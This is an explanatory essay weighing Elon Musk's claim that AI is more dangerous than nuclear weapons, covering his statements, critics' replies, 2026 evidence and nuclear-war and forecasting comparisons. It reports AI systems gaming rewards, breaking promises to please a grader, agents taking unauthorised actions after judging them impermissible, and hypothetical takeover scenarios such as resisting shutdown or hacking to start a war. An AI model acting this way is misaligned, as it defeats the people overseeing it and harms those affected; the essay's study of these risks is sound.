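# Elon Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons

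## What did Musk claim, and what did he mean by it?

Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned since 2014 that artificial intelligence (AI) could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 2 August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, on Twitter and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* reproduced a companion tweet: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." Musk called that outcome "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and is not needed after that.

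The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported that thousands of people passed on the warning and that Musk had also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book on the same danger. Other writers had already developed the argument Musk was repeating, along with terms for discussing it. Narrow AI is built for one or a few tasks, such as driving a car or playing the board game Go. General AI could do most of the mental work a person can do. A superintelligence, which Musk calls "digital superintelligence", would be far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of that work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. A global catastrophe is less severe because it kills a large share of humanity without ending it. This difference matters when comparing AI with nuclear war.

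Musk adopted one part of Bostrom's case almost unchanged. Bostrom argues that once a machine reaches human level, it may improve itself and quickly surpass that level, and that nothing guarantees its goals will be humane. In a passage that Pasick quotes, Bostrom calls it possible, "and probably technically easier", to build a superintelligence that cares about nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. Even without hating anyone, such a machine would have reason to seize computers and energy and to resist people who tried to stop it, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. A system smarter than people, with goals that people do not share, would be very hard to control. The usual term for the result is loss of control, meaning that AI systems pursue ends their makers did not intend and people cannot stop or correct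 them.

Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* recounts a talk at a 2014 Vanity Fair conference in which Musk imagined a system designed to get rid of e-mail spam that decides the best way is to get rid of humans. When the interviewer asked whether people could escape on his rockets, Musk said probably not, since the apocalypse "may follow people from Earth". Four years later he recommended a colony on Mars as a hedge against a third world war, because enough of civilisation would survive there to shorten the dark age on Earth. Together, the two remarks give the nuclear comparison a fairly precise meaning. In Musk's view, civilisation could restart after a nuclear war, but a hostile superintelligence might leave nowhere to restart from.

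### From "potentially" to "far"

On 24 October 2014, Musk took questions at a centenary event for the aeronautics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," and compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. He said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what he had in mind. The imagery made headlines, but his claim was cautious. Live Science's *Elon Musk* reports his guess that AI is "probably" the biggest existential threat, and that he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some regulatory oversight, maybe national and international. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) described this as a call for an international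 regulatory framework, which is firmer than what he said.

Within a month he gave a timeframe for the danger. Edge.org, a website on which scientists and writers debate, had published a conversation called "The Myth of AI". *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, describes the conversation as partly a response to Bostrom's book and to comments by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Musk's reply appeared on the site and disappeared within minutes, but Business Insider kept the text. He wrote that, leaving narrow AI aside, progress was close to exponential, and that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could know how fast it was. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," he wrote, "10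 years at most." IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that his spokespeople confirmed he wrote it. He had meant it as a private e-mail to John Brockman, the founder of Edge, so it is decent evidence of what he believed, rather than what he thought the public would respond to well.

The five years ended in November 2019 and the ten in November 2024, and no disaster of that kind happened in either period. Weeks before the second deadline, Musk still placed the danger in the future. Fortune (2024) quoted him telling an investment summit in Riyadh that AI was most likely going to be great, with a chance of perhaps 10% to 20% "that it goes bad". He also expected AI to match anything a human can do within a year or two. Read plainly, his old forecast was wrong. If it is read as a forecast of risk rather than of an event, hardly any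 outcome could have counted against it. The failed forecast is evidence against his sense of timing but much weaker evidence about the danger itself, because Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a date.

By 2017 Musk had dropped most of his hedges. Speaking to US state governors in July, he called AI the biggest risk "that we face as a civilization". In August, while North Korea was threatening a missile strike on Guam, he tweeted that AI carried "Vastly more risk than North Korea". *Elon Musk* (Segarra, 2017) reproduces that tweet and a follow-up, in which Musk argued that governments regulate cars, planes, food and drugs because they endanger the public, and should regulate AI too. The North Korea comparison is a weaker claim than the one from 2014, because it compares AI with one small arsenal in one crisis. Someone could accept it and still think the world's nuclear weapons as a whole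 are more dangerous than AI.

Musk made the strongest version of the claim on 11 March 2018 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas, where he answered questions from the audience for 80 minutes. According to Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk*, he said, "Mark my words: AI is far more dangerous than nukes." Most retellings omit the distinction he drew between narrow AI and digital superintelligence. Syrmopoulos's *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'* quotes him as saying that narrow AI would bring lost jobs and better weaponry but "is not a fundamental, species-level risk", while digital superintelligence is. His claim was therefore about a kind of machine that did not exist when he made it.

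Musk had already drawn this boundary in the Edge comment, where he excluded narrow AI. About ten days before Austin, he also complained on Twitter that the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had missed the difference between narrow AI, such as a car's, and general AI. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments* (Morris, 2018) reproduced the complaint, in which Musk credited general AI with a million times more computing power and "an open-ended utility function". A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, so that the system picks whatever action raises the score. An open-ended one has no point at which the job is done, so the pi-calculator never stops, whereas a self-driving car stops when it reaches its destination.

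Musk's claim grew stronger between 2014 and 2018, and so required more support. In 2014 he called AI "potentially more dangerous", which requires only that AI could lead to an outcome worse than nuclear war. "Far more dangerous", his phrase in Austin in 2018, sounds like a claim about expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. A very large harm might not meet that standard if its probability were very small. Musk argued in Austin from the size of the harm and the speed of progress, but didn't address the probability.

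Musk offered two kinds of evidence that AI is advancing quickly. He said he was close to the cutting edge and it scared him, which an audience has no way to check. He also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He told the governors that people had thought a machine would never beat the best human player, or not for 20 years, and then AlphaGo "absolutely crushed" the best. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018), the festival magazine's account of the talks, adds that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in about 70 hours. AlphaGo is narrow AI by Musk's own definition, so it cannot show that superintelligence is near. Still, he gets some support from the experts' misjudgment of the pace and from AlphaGo Zero's ability to learn without human games to copy. His response to the experts who disagreed was weaker. In the version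 printed by The Irish Times, he argued that smart people define themselves by their intelligence and so dislike the idea that a machine could be smarter. That might explain why the experts would make a mistake, but it is not evidence that they made one.

A month after Austin, Musk described a different danger. In the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, as Fortune (2018) reported, he warned that whoever develops a "godlike digital super-intelligence" could take over the world and become an immortal dictator. In this case, the danger comes from an owner whose AI does what it is told. Musk's "danger of AI" covers both kinds of risk, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the other.

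### The case for a regulator

Musk gave his fullest account of what he wanted done on 15 July 2017, at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk first warned about AI and argued for regulating it early, then said that robots would do everything better than people. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview* has a transcript of the exchange.

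Musk argued for proactive regulation of AI, meaning rules and oversight that exist before serious harm occurs. Normally, he said, bad things happen, the public protests, and after many years a government sets up an agency over the companies' objections. Society could withstand that delay with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, because they harmed some people but did not threaten society as a whole. He believed AI does threaten civilisation as a whole, so rules made after a disaster would come too late, and nobody may be in a position to learn from it. He also argued that companies will not slow down by themselves, because if one holds back while a competitor builds AI, the competitor will "crush" it, and shareholders will ask why it is not going faster. In his view, only a regulator can tell "all the teams in the game" to pause, and let them continue once it is convinced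 that this is safe.

The point about competition is the strongest. It holds for any dangerous technology with a prize for the winner, whether or not superintelligence is possible, and it implies that even a company head who fully believes the warning will race if no regulator steps in. The claim that the disaster would be irreversible rests entirely on Bostrom's argument, and the governors heard little of that. When John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked what leaders should do, Musk told a story about "a deep intelligence in the network" with orders to maximise the value of a share portfolio. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, the system buys defence stocks, bets against consumer stocks and tries to start a war by hacking an airline's routing server, sending a passenger jet over a war zone and tipping off the combatants that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Musk borrowed the details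 from the Malaysia Airlines jet shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and stressed that he did not think an AI had done it.

The story has the same structure as Bostrom's, in which an AI pursues a harmless-sounding goal without scruples about the means. But the AI in this story hacks and lies, which doesn't obviously require more intelligence than the best humans have, and the result is a war rather than extinction. The story is therefore hard to place on either side of the line Musk drew in Austin eight months later.

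His model for the regulator was aviation and car safety. Tesla answers to the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency, and SpaceX to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Musk admitted that being regulated is irksome, but said that if you asked people whether they would abolish the FAA and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners in a bad quarter, they would say "Hell no". Aviation shows that an industry can flourish under close supervision. The example is awkward, though, because by Musk's own account such agencies are set up after the accidents, so it can't show whether good rules could be written before the first one.

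### What he proposed, and how the governors took it

Doug Ducey of Arizona, who had spent his time in office cutting regulations, was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Ducey said that if someone came up with a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would insist on banning it, and then there would be no natural gas. He asked what rules Musk had in mind beyond "slow down".

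Musk proposed a standard regulatory agency that would first gain insight into what AI developers are doing and, once it understood the situation, make rules for public safety. He predicted that the companies, "most of them, not mine", would "squawk" about innovation and threaten to move to China, but said Boeing had not moved there. On a Tesla earnings call in early August, he repeated that insight "is different from oversight" and should come first. He added, in the remarks printed by Korosec (2017) in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. By then, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and several roboticists had publicly objected to the speech.

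This is a reasonable but incomplete reply to Ducey. If a government does not understand what it is dealing with, it can pay people to find out. But Musk did not say what evidence should convince the regulator that a system is safe, which systems it would examine, what would trigger the pause, or who would restrain developers abroad, though he had mentioned international oversight at MIT. The Boeing example is relevant to the worry that American firms will leave, but not to the risk that a foreign rival will keep going while American teams wait. That risk follows from Musk's own argument about competition between companies, applied to countries. If he still held to the ten years in his Edge comment, only seven were left to found the agency, learn the field and write the rules.

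Hickenlooper was impressed. "You could have heard a pin drop," he told NPR in an interview carried by KPBS, *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), and he compared the experience to being in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison. He also gave his own reason for regulating early, which was that people fight rules that take away something they already have. He suggested that governors of both parties work through possible solutions together. The impression seems to have faded for most of the others. NBC News approached nearly 20 of the governors in 2025 for *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*, and only Terry McAuliffe of Virginia offered any detailed recollection. He said Musk had "scared a lot of the governors in the room". Dennis Daugaard of South Dakota remembered only that Musk was worried about AI.

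### The warhead in place of the aircraft

In Austin, Musk still wanted a regulator, but he now compared AI to nuclear warheads. He argued that it would be insane to let anyone who likes build warheads, and that AI is far more dangerous, so it is "insane" that AI has no regulatory oversight. Even if AI is the larger danger, the argument has a gap. Warheads already existed, but the superintelligence that Musk considered more dangerous did not, and the companies he wanted to oversee were building what he himself called narrow AI. To justify regulating those companies, he needs a further premise, that ordinary research leads to superintelligence and may get there before anyone notices. Musk mostly took this premise for granted, though Bostrom's argument about rapid self-improvement supplies something like it.

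Aircraft and warheads also call for different kinds of control. Aviation regulators inspect aircraft so that people can fly safely, and any company may build aircraft that pass. Nuclear controls aim to keep the number of owners small, have to reach across borders, and bar private firms from keeping a warhead, however carefully engineered. The aviation model applied to AI would license companies to build a superintelligence once they had passed the tests, while the warhead model would forbid them to build one at all.

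In Austin, Musk asked for a public body with "insight and oversight to confirm that everyone is developing AI safely", which again follows the aviation model. Nobody proposes an agency like that for nuclear warheads. Either he asked for much less than his comparison would justify, or he was comparing how serious the dangers are and didn't mean that AI should be regulated like warheads. The second, milder reading fits the rest of what he said. He had told investors that AI would bring great benefits, and in Austin, as Preliasco records, he hoped for a benign AI with which people could achieve a "symbiosis", perhaps through a direct link between brains and computers.

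## Why did Zuckerberg and leading AI researchers reject the warning, and were they right?

On 23 July 2017, eight days after Musk spoke to the governors, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took questions on live video. A viewer who had recently watched an interview with Musk asked Zuckerberg about AI. He said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called it "pretty irresponsible". According to the World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI*, his reasoning was that anyone who argues against AI is arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis for sick people. Musk replied on Twitter two days later: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

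That evening Zuckerberg wrote a post about what AI could do for healthcare and self-driving cars (Vanian, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*). The benefits are real, and a regulator with the power to halt research could delay them. But his examples were narrow AI, which Musk did not consider a threat to the species. A list of benefits also can't show that there is no danger, though Musk's tweet contained no argument at all.

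*Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes an earlier discussion between the two men, over dinner at Zuckerberg's home in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014. Two researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other executives joined them, and the Facebook side tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong. Yann LeCun, who led the laboratory, remembered Musk saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

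Metz also reported on a private conference at Asilomar in California in January 2017, where nine panellists were asked whether superintelligence was possible. Each said yes until it was Musk's turn. He said "No", and the audience laughed because everyone knew he believed the opposite. The experts on that stage did not think the idea absurd. The critics mostly dispute when such a machine might arrive and whether it would do any harm.

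### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known objection in 2015. He wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that worrying about evil superintelligence now is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, when "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" In an interview that year for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" to such a machine from his and his colleagues' work. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that AI might need hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did.

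Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, was blunter in May 2020. The Independent's *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism* quotes him as saying that Musk "has no idea what he is talking about", that there is no such thing as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that "we are nowhere near matching human intelligence". Musk's entire reply was "Facebook sucks". Pesenti considered AGI a meaningless concept, which was awkward for Facebook because, according to Fortune (2020), LeCun had set up the company's AI laboratory with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence.

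The danger doesn't depend on sentience, because Bostrom's pi-calculator has to plan but doesn't have to feel anything. The timing of superintelligence matters more. If it were centuries away, safety research could wait, and nobody would know enough about its design to do the research well. But the right time to start also depends on how long the preparations take. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, made roughly this point to Metz in 2018. He found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme, and wanted to use the quiet years to prepare "for when things get serious in the decades to come".

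Researchers had also misjudged the pace before. Metz reported that two weeks before DeepMind unveiled a machine that could beat a professional at Go, LeCun had called such a machine unlikely. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who had surveyed 300 leading researchers, told Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, that most expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years.

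Those long estimates look very poor in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, a pace that would turn one hour into 64 hours within two years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results with much longer tasks and found that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly, some of them exponentially, and becoming harder to measure. A long horizon does not make a model reliable, because the model still fails half the time on tasks of that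 length.

Superintelligence does not exist yet, and the 50 years in Walsh's survey run until 2067, so that forecast could still prove right. But researchers chose such distant dates because they saw no path from the systems of the time to general ones, and systems trained with the same broad methods now do much of the work that skilled programmers do. Musk's ten-year deadline was too short, but the pace of progress since then fits his view better than the half-century forecast.

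### What the builders knew

Two days after the governors' meeting, the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks told an audience at MIT that people who issue such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He said that those who work in the field know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports that he preferred to talk about regulating the self-driving system in Musk's Teslas. Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics added, "We will always be in charge of our technology," which is an assertion without a supporting argument.

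Brooks's point about who gives the warnings was doubtful even then. Metz found that many researchers, including the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the self-learning methods behind AlphaGo offered a path to superintelligence. In March 2018, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, could still call worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists, but five years later that description was no longer plausible. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that by June 2023 both Hinton and Bengio had publicly said they feared what AI might become. Because the three prizewinners disagree, neither side can settle the question by citing credentials.

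People who build AI also complain that when outsiders see a machine do one difficult thing, they assume it has the general ability of a person who could do the same. This was fair in 2017. Scharping pointed out that a program that excels at chess cannot do something as simple as describe a chair, and that a security robot had just driven into a fountain.

The complaint still has some merit. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found the recent acceleration mainly in those two fields and warned that it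 may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

This is a much smaller gap than the one Brooks described, and not every danger requires good judgment. Breaking into a computer system is a software problem, and the intruder knows at once whether the attempt worked. Hacking was the hard part of the story Musk told the governors, in which a system starts a war to raise the value of a share portfolio.

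Brooks raised a better objection in March 2018, in a debate with the writer Sam Harris at a conference in Palm Springs. Harris argued that an arms race might leave no time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks replied, implying that nobody could prove the argument right or wrong. The argument was largely untestable in 2018, but researchers have since found ways to test one part of it, the claim that training can give a system aims that nobody chose.

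### Would a machine want to take over?

LeCun has long said that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In April 2023 Musk told Tucker Carlson that AI had "the potential of civilization destruction", and that the probability was "non-trivial" however small one thought it. LeCun called this "completely false" (Adhikary, 2023, *'Completely ridiculous'*). He said systems would take over only if people built them with a desire to do so, and that even among humans, the most intelligent are not the ones who want to dominate. A few weeks later he described the fear as "a projection of human nature on machines". He agreed that machines would eventually outsmart people, but said they would run in a data centre that people could turn off. If a design proves unsafe, he added, "you just don't build it." He compared the worry with asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had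 built one. Engineers later made turbojets very reliable.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a lust for power, so the remark about human ambition doesn't answer it. The turbojet comparison holds only if engineers can learn from failures, which Musk denies in the case of superintelligence. LeCun's claim about design is a more serious objection, because if developers decide a system's goals, they can leave out any dangerous ones.

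Developers have less control over a modern AI system's aims than the word "design" suggests. They reward some outputs over others, and training adjusts the system until it scores well. Metz gave an early example from OpenAI, which trained a system to collect points in a boat-racing game. The system got its points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Zuckerberg himself told Congress in April 2018 that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand".

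*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested the point directly on versions of OpenAI's o3 model. These were saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training, and in which an automated grader scored the model's work. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

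In the late version of the model, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap, which shows how much beliefs about the grader influence the model, grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. Højmark and colleagues also found a rising trend across 14 coding tests, although its strength varied by test. The model's leanings changed comparatively little when they set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other.

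OpenAI did not set out to build a model that ranks its grader above its developers, so LeCun is wrong if he means that a system can have only the aims people deliberately give it. These versions had no safety training, so the finding does not describe the products OpenAI sells. Pleasing a grader is also different from wanting to dominate anyone. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such a model might eventually try to seize control of the reward process itself, but their experiment didn't test that.

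Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers largely by themselves, did things their developers had not authorised. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In some cases the agent considered in its written reasoning whether a step was ethical or permitted, then took it anyway. Bengio argues that there is reason to believe graders had rewarded successful cheating in earlier training.

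LeCun instead blames leaky sandboxes, meaning test environments that should have been sealed off from the outside world, according to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026). Better seals would help, and OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. But a leak doesn't explain why an agent that got out then did something its developers did not want. The delays also weaken the case for "you just don't build it", because that safeguard works only if developers notice the problem in time and then stop. Musk had told the governors why a company in a race would not stop.

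In 2023 LeCun also rejected the idea of a "hard take-off", in which a system improves itself beyond human level the minute somebody turns it on, arguing that no real process stays exponential for very long. That is true of exponential processes in general, but self-improvement would only have to last until machines had overtaken people, and nobody knows where it would level off.

The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to METR's assessment, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. The public cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence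 METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is right, AI is already speeding up its own development, though over months and with people still involved. LeCun was right to doubt that AI would improve itself overnight, but slower self-improvement could still be too fast for the people who are supposed to supervise it.

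This evidence doesn't settle how much harm a loss of control would do. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to hold on to an unintended aim, act on it at large scale and defeat the people who tried to stop it. The agents in OpenAI's cases were mostly finishing assigned work by forbidden means, and Forlini describes none that the company couldn't stop. The 2026 evidence makes it more believable that a system could hold on to an unintended aim, but gives little indication of whether one could defeat the people trying to stop it.

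### Self-driving cars, present harms and frightened teenagers

In 2018, Musk complained about a partly joking remark by Steven Pinker. Pinker had said on a Wired podcast that if Musk were serious about the threat, "he'd stop building those self-driving cars", which Pinker called the first advanced AI people would see. He added that Musk evidently did not expect his cars to "make a beeline across sidewalks and parks". Musk's distinction between narrow and general AI is a good answer to this. Morris took Musk's side, though he granted that Tesla's Autopilot might contribute something to general AI. Even if Musk were acting inconsistently, he could still be right about the risk.

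The boundary Musk drew between narrow and general AI has blurred since then. Companies now use general-purpose models for narrow jobs, and some of the agents in OpenAI's cases were doing routine research when they went wrong. This weakens Pinker's inference from well-behaved cars, but it also makes it harder for Musk to argue that all the serious danger lies in a machine nobody has built yet.

Most of the experts who answered Musk in Scharping's article wanted to focus on existing AI systems. Walsh agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating, but he meant "the stupid AI we have today": biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, the loss of privacy and the distortion of political debate. Martin Ford, who writes about automation and jobs, called Musk's fears legitimate but thought the danger was at least 30 to 50 years away, and warned that restrictions would make the United States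 lose its race with China. Etzioni said that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming" and opposed creating a new regulator.

The harms Walsh described were real, and he was right that they did not depend on superintelligence. But he put them ahead of superintelligence partly because he thought it was half a century away and expected safety researchers to have worked out the safeguards by then. If it arrives much sooner, that reason no longer holds. A government can also work on both problems at once, and the agency Musk proposed, which would begin by finding out what developers were doing, would have been useful for either.

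More recently, LeCun has argued that the alarm is itself harmful. In May 2026 he called warnings of mass unemployment and extinction "extremely destructive" and said they had left a small proportion of high-school students depressed. He also advised people not to listen to chief executives, who have an interest in making their products look powerful. Angelo (2026), in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, noted that no research maps how job warnings affect such students. The nearest evidence was a Gallup poll in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 said AI made them anxious or angry, up from 22% a year before, but the poll does not separate fear of extinction from fear about jobs. LeCun may be right about the distress, which is a reason to word warnings carefully but does not affect whether they are true.

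### The sceptics in 2026

LeCun has not changed his view. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start AMI Labs, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, a dead end. In October he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Later that month he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that progress would come gradually, field by field. He also said that current AI replays knowledge humans have already built up, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report. That exception is large, since AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software.

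Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he describes many of the young people at AI companies who worry about it as naive and not really engineers. Jordan is repeating Brooks's 2017 argument, but about employees of the companies that build the systems.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a better case because they don't have to deny AI's progress. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and that people should not treat it as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational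 change will limit the effects more than the technology will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers find better ways to test drugs.

This argument challenges Musk's claim that rules made after the first harm will come too late. If institutions adopt AI slowly, they have time to notice and correct failures. Kapoor and colleagues still want serious reform of institutions and a range of defences, with much more effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making each developer's own model safe would not be enough.

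The weak point is that these bottlenecks mostly slow down people who want to use AI properly. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, retrain its staff and persuade its patients, but an AI agent can break into a computer system without any of these steps. AI laboratories are also unusual in that they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have it.

Kapoor and colleagues take that last possibility seriously and are testing it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, and they doubt that success on the first kind will lead to automated research. In their first trial, frontier agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. They plan to repeat the trial regularly with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, the case for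 expecting a slow transition will be much weaker.

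## Is advanced AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons?

Even if the sceptics have underrated AI, Musk's comparison could still be wrong, because nuclear weapons are extremely dangerous. "More dangerous" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a disaster is more likely, that the worst case is worse, or that the danger is harder to control. AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one of these senses and less dangerous in another.

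### The worst a nuclear war could do

Nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of those were deployed. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) puts 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert on ballistic missiles. The world total is still falling, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), who wrote that chapter, count roughly 130 more usable warheads than a year earlier.

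A large nuclear war would probably kill far more people through hunger than through explosions. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, dim the sun and cool the planet for about a decade. In climate, crop and fishery models from 2022, a week-long war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with 4,400 warheads, kills about 360 million people directly. Crop production falls by around 90% within four years. More than 5 billion of the model's 6.7 billion people starve by the end of the second year. The starvation estimate assumes that countries stop trading food.

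A global nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, but it would not cause human extinction. Australia and New Zealand would fare better than most countries, and many people live far from any likely target. Nobody has been able to test models of nuclear winter against a real war, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that some forecasters doubt a nuclear winter would follow even a global exchange.

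If Bostrom is right about superintelligence, the worst case for AI is human extinction, which supports Musk's claim. But the support is weak. Physics limits what a warhead can do, while nobody knows the limits of a machine that does not exist, so it is easy to imagine one worse than any weapon. Comparing worst cases means little without some idea of how likely each one is.

### What the forecasters said

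The Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate those probabilities in 2022 with a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Eighty-nine were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics and no more than a couple of years ahead. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and related subjects. From June to October, participants made individual forecasts, debated them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

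Because forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, the institute rewarded people on those questions for correctly guessing what other participants would answer, and it gave further prizes for good written arguments. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The medians below come from the institute's account of the nuclear forecasts and from Hadshar, who co-wrote its account of the AI forecasts.

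| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Whether they would accept Musk's claim therefore depends on which disaster he meant. Experts considered AI the more likely cause of both, but about 30 AI experts judged AI, while 13 nuclear experts judged nuclear weapons. People who find a danger alarming are more likely to make a career of studying it, so the superforecasters, who judged both dangers, provide a better comparison.

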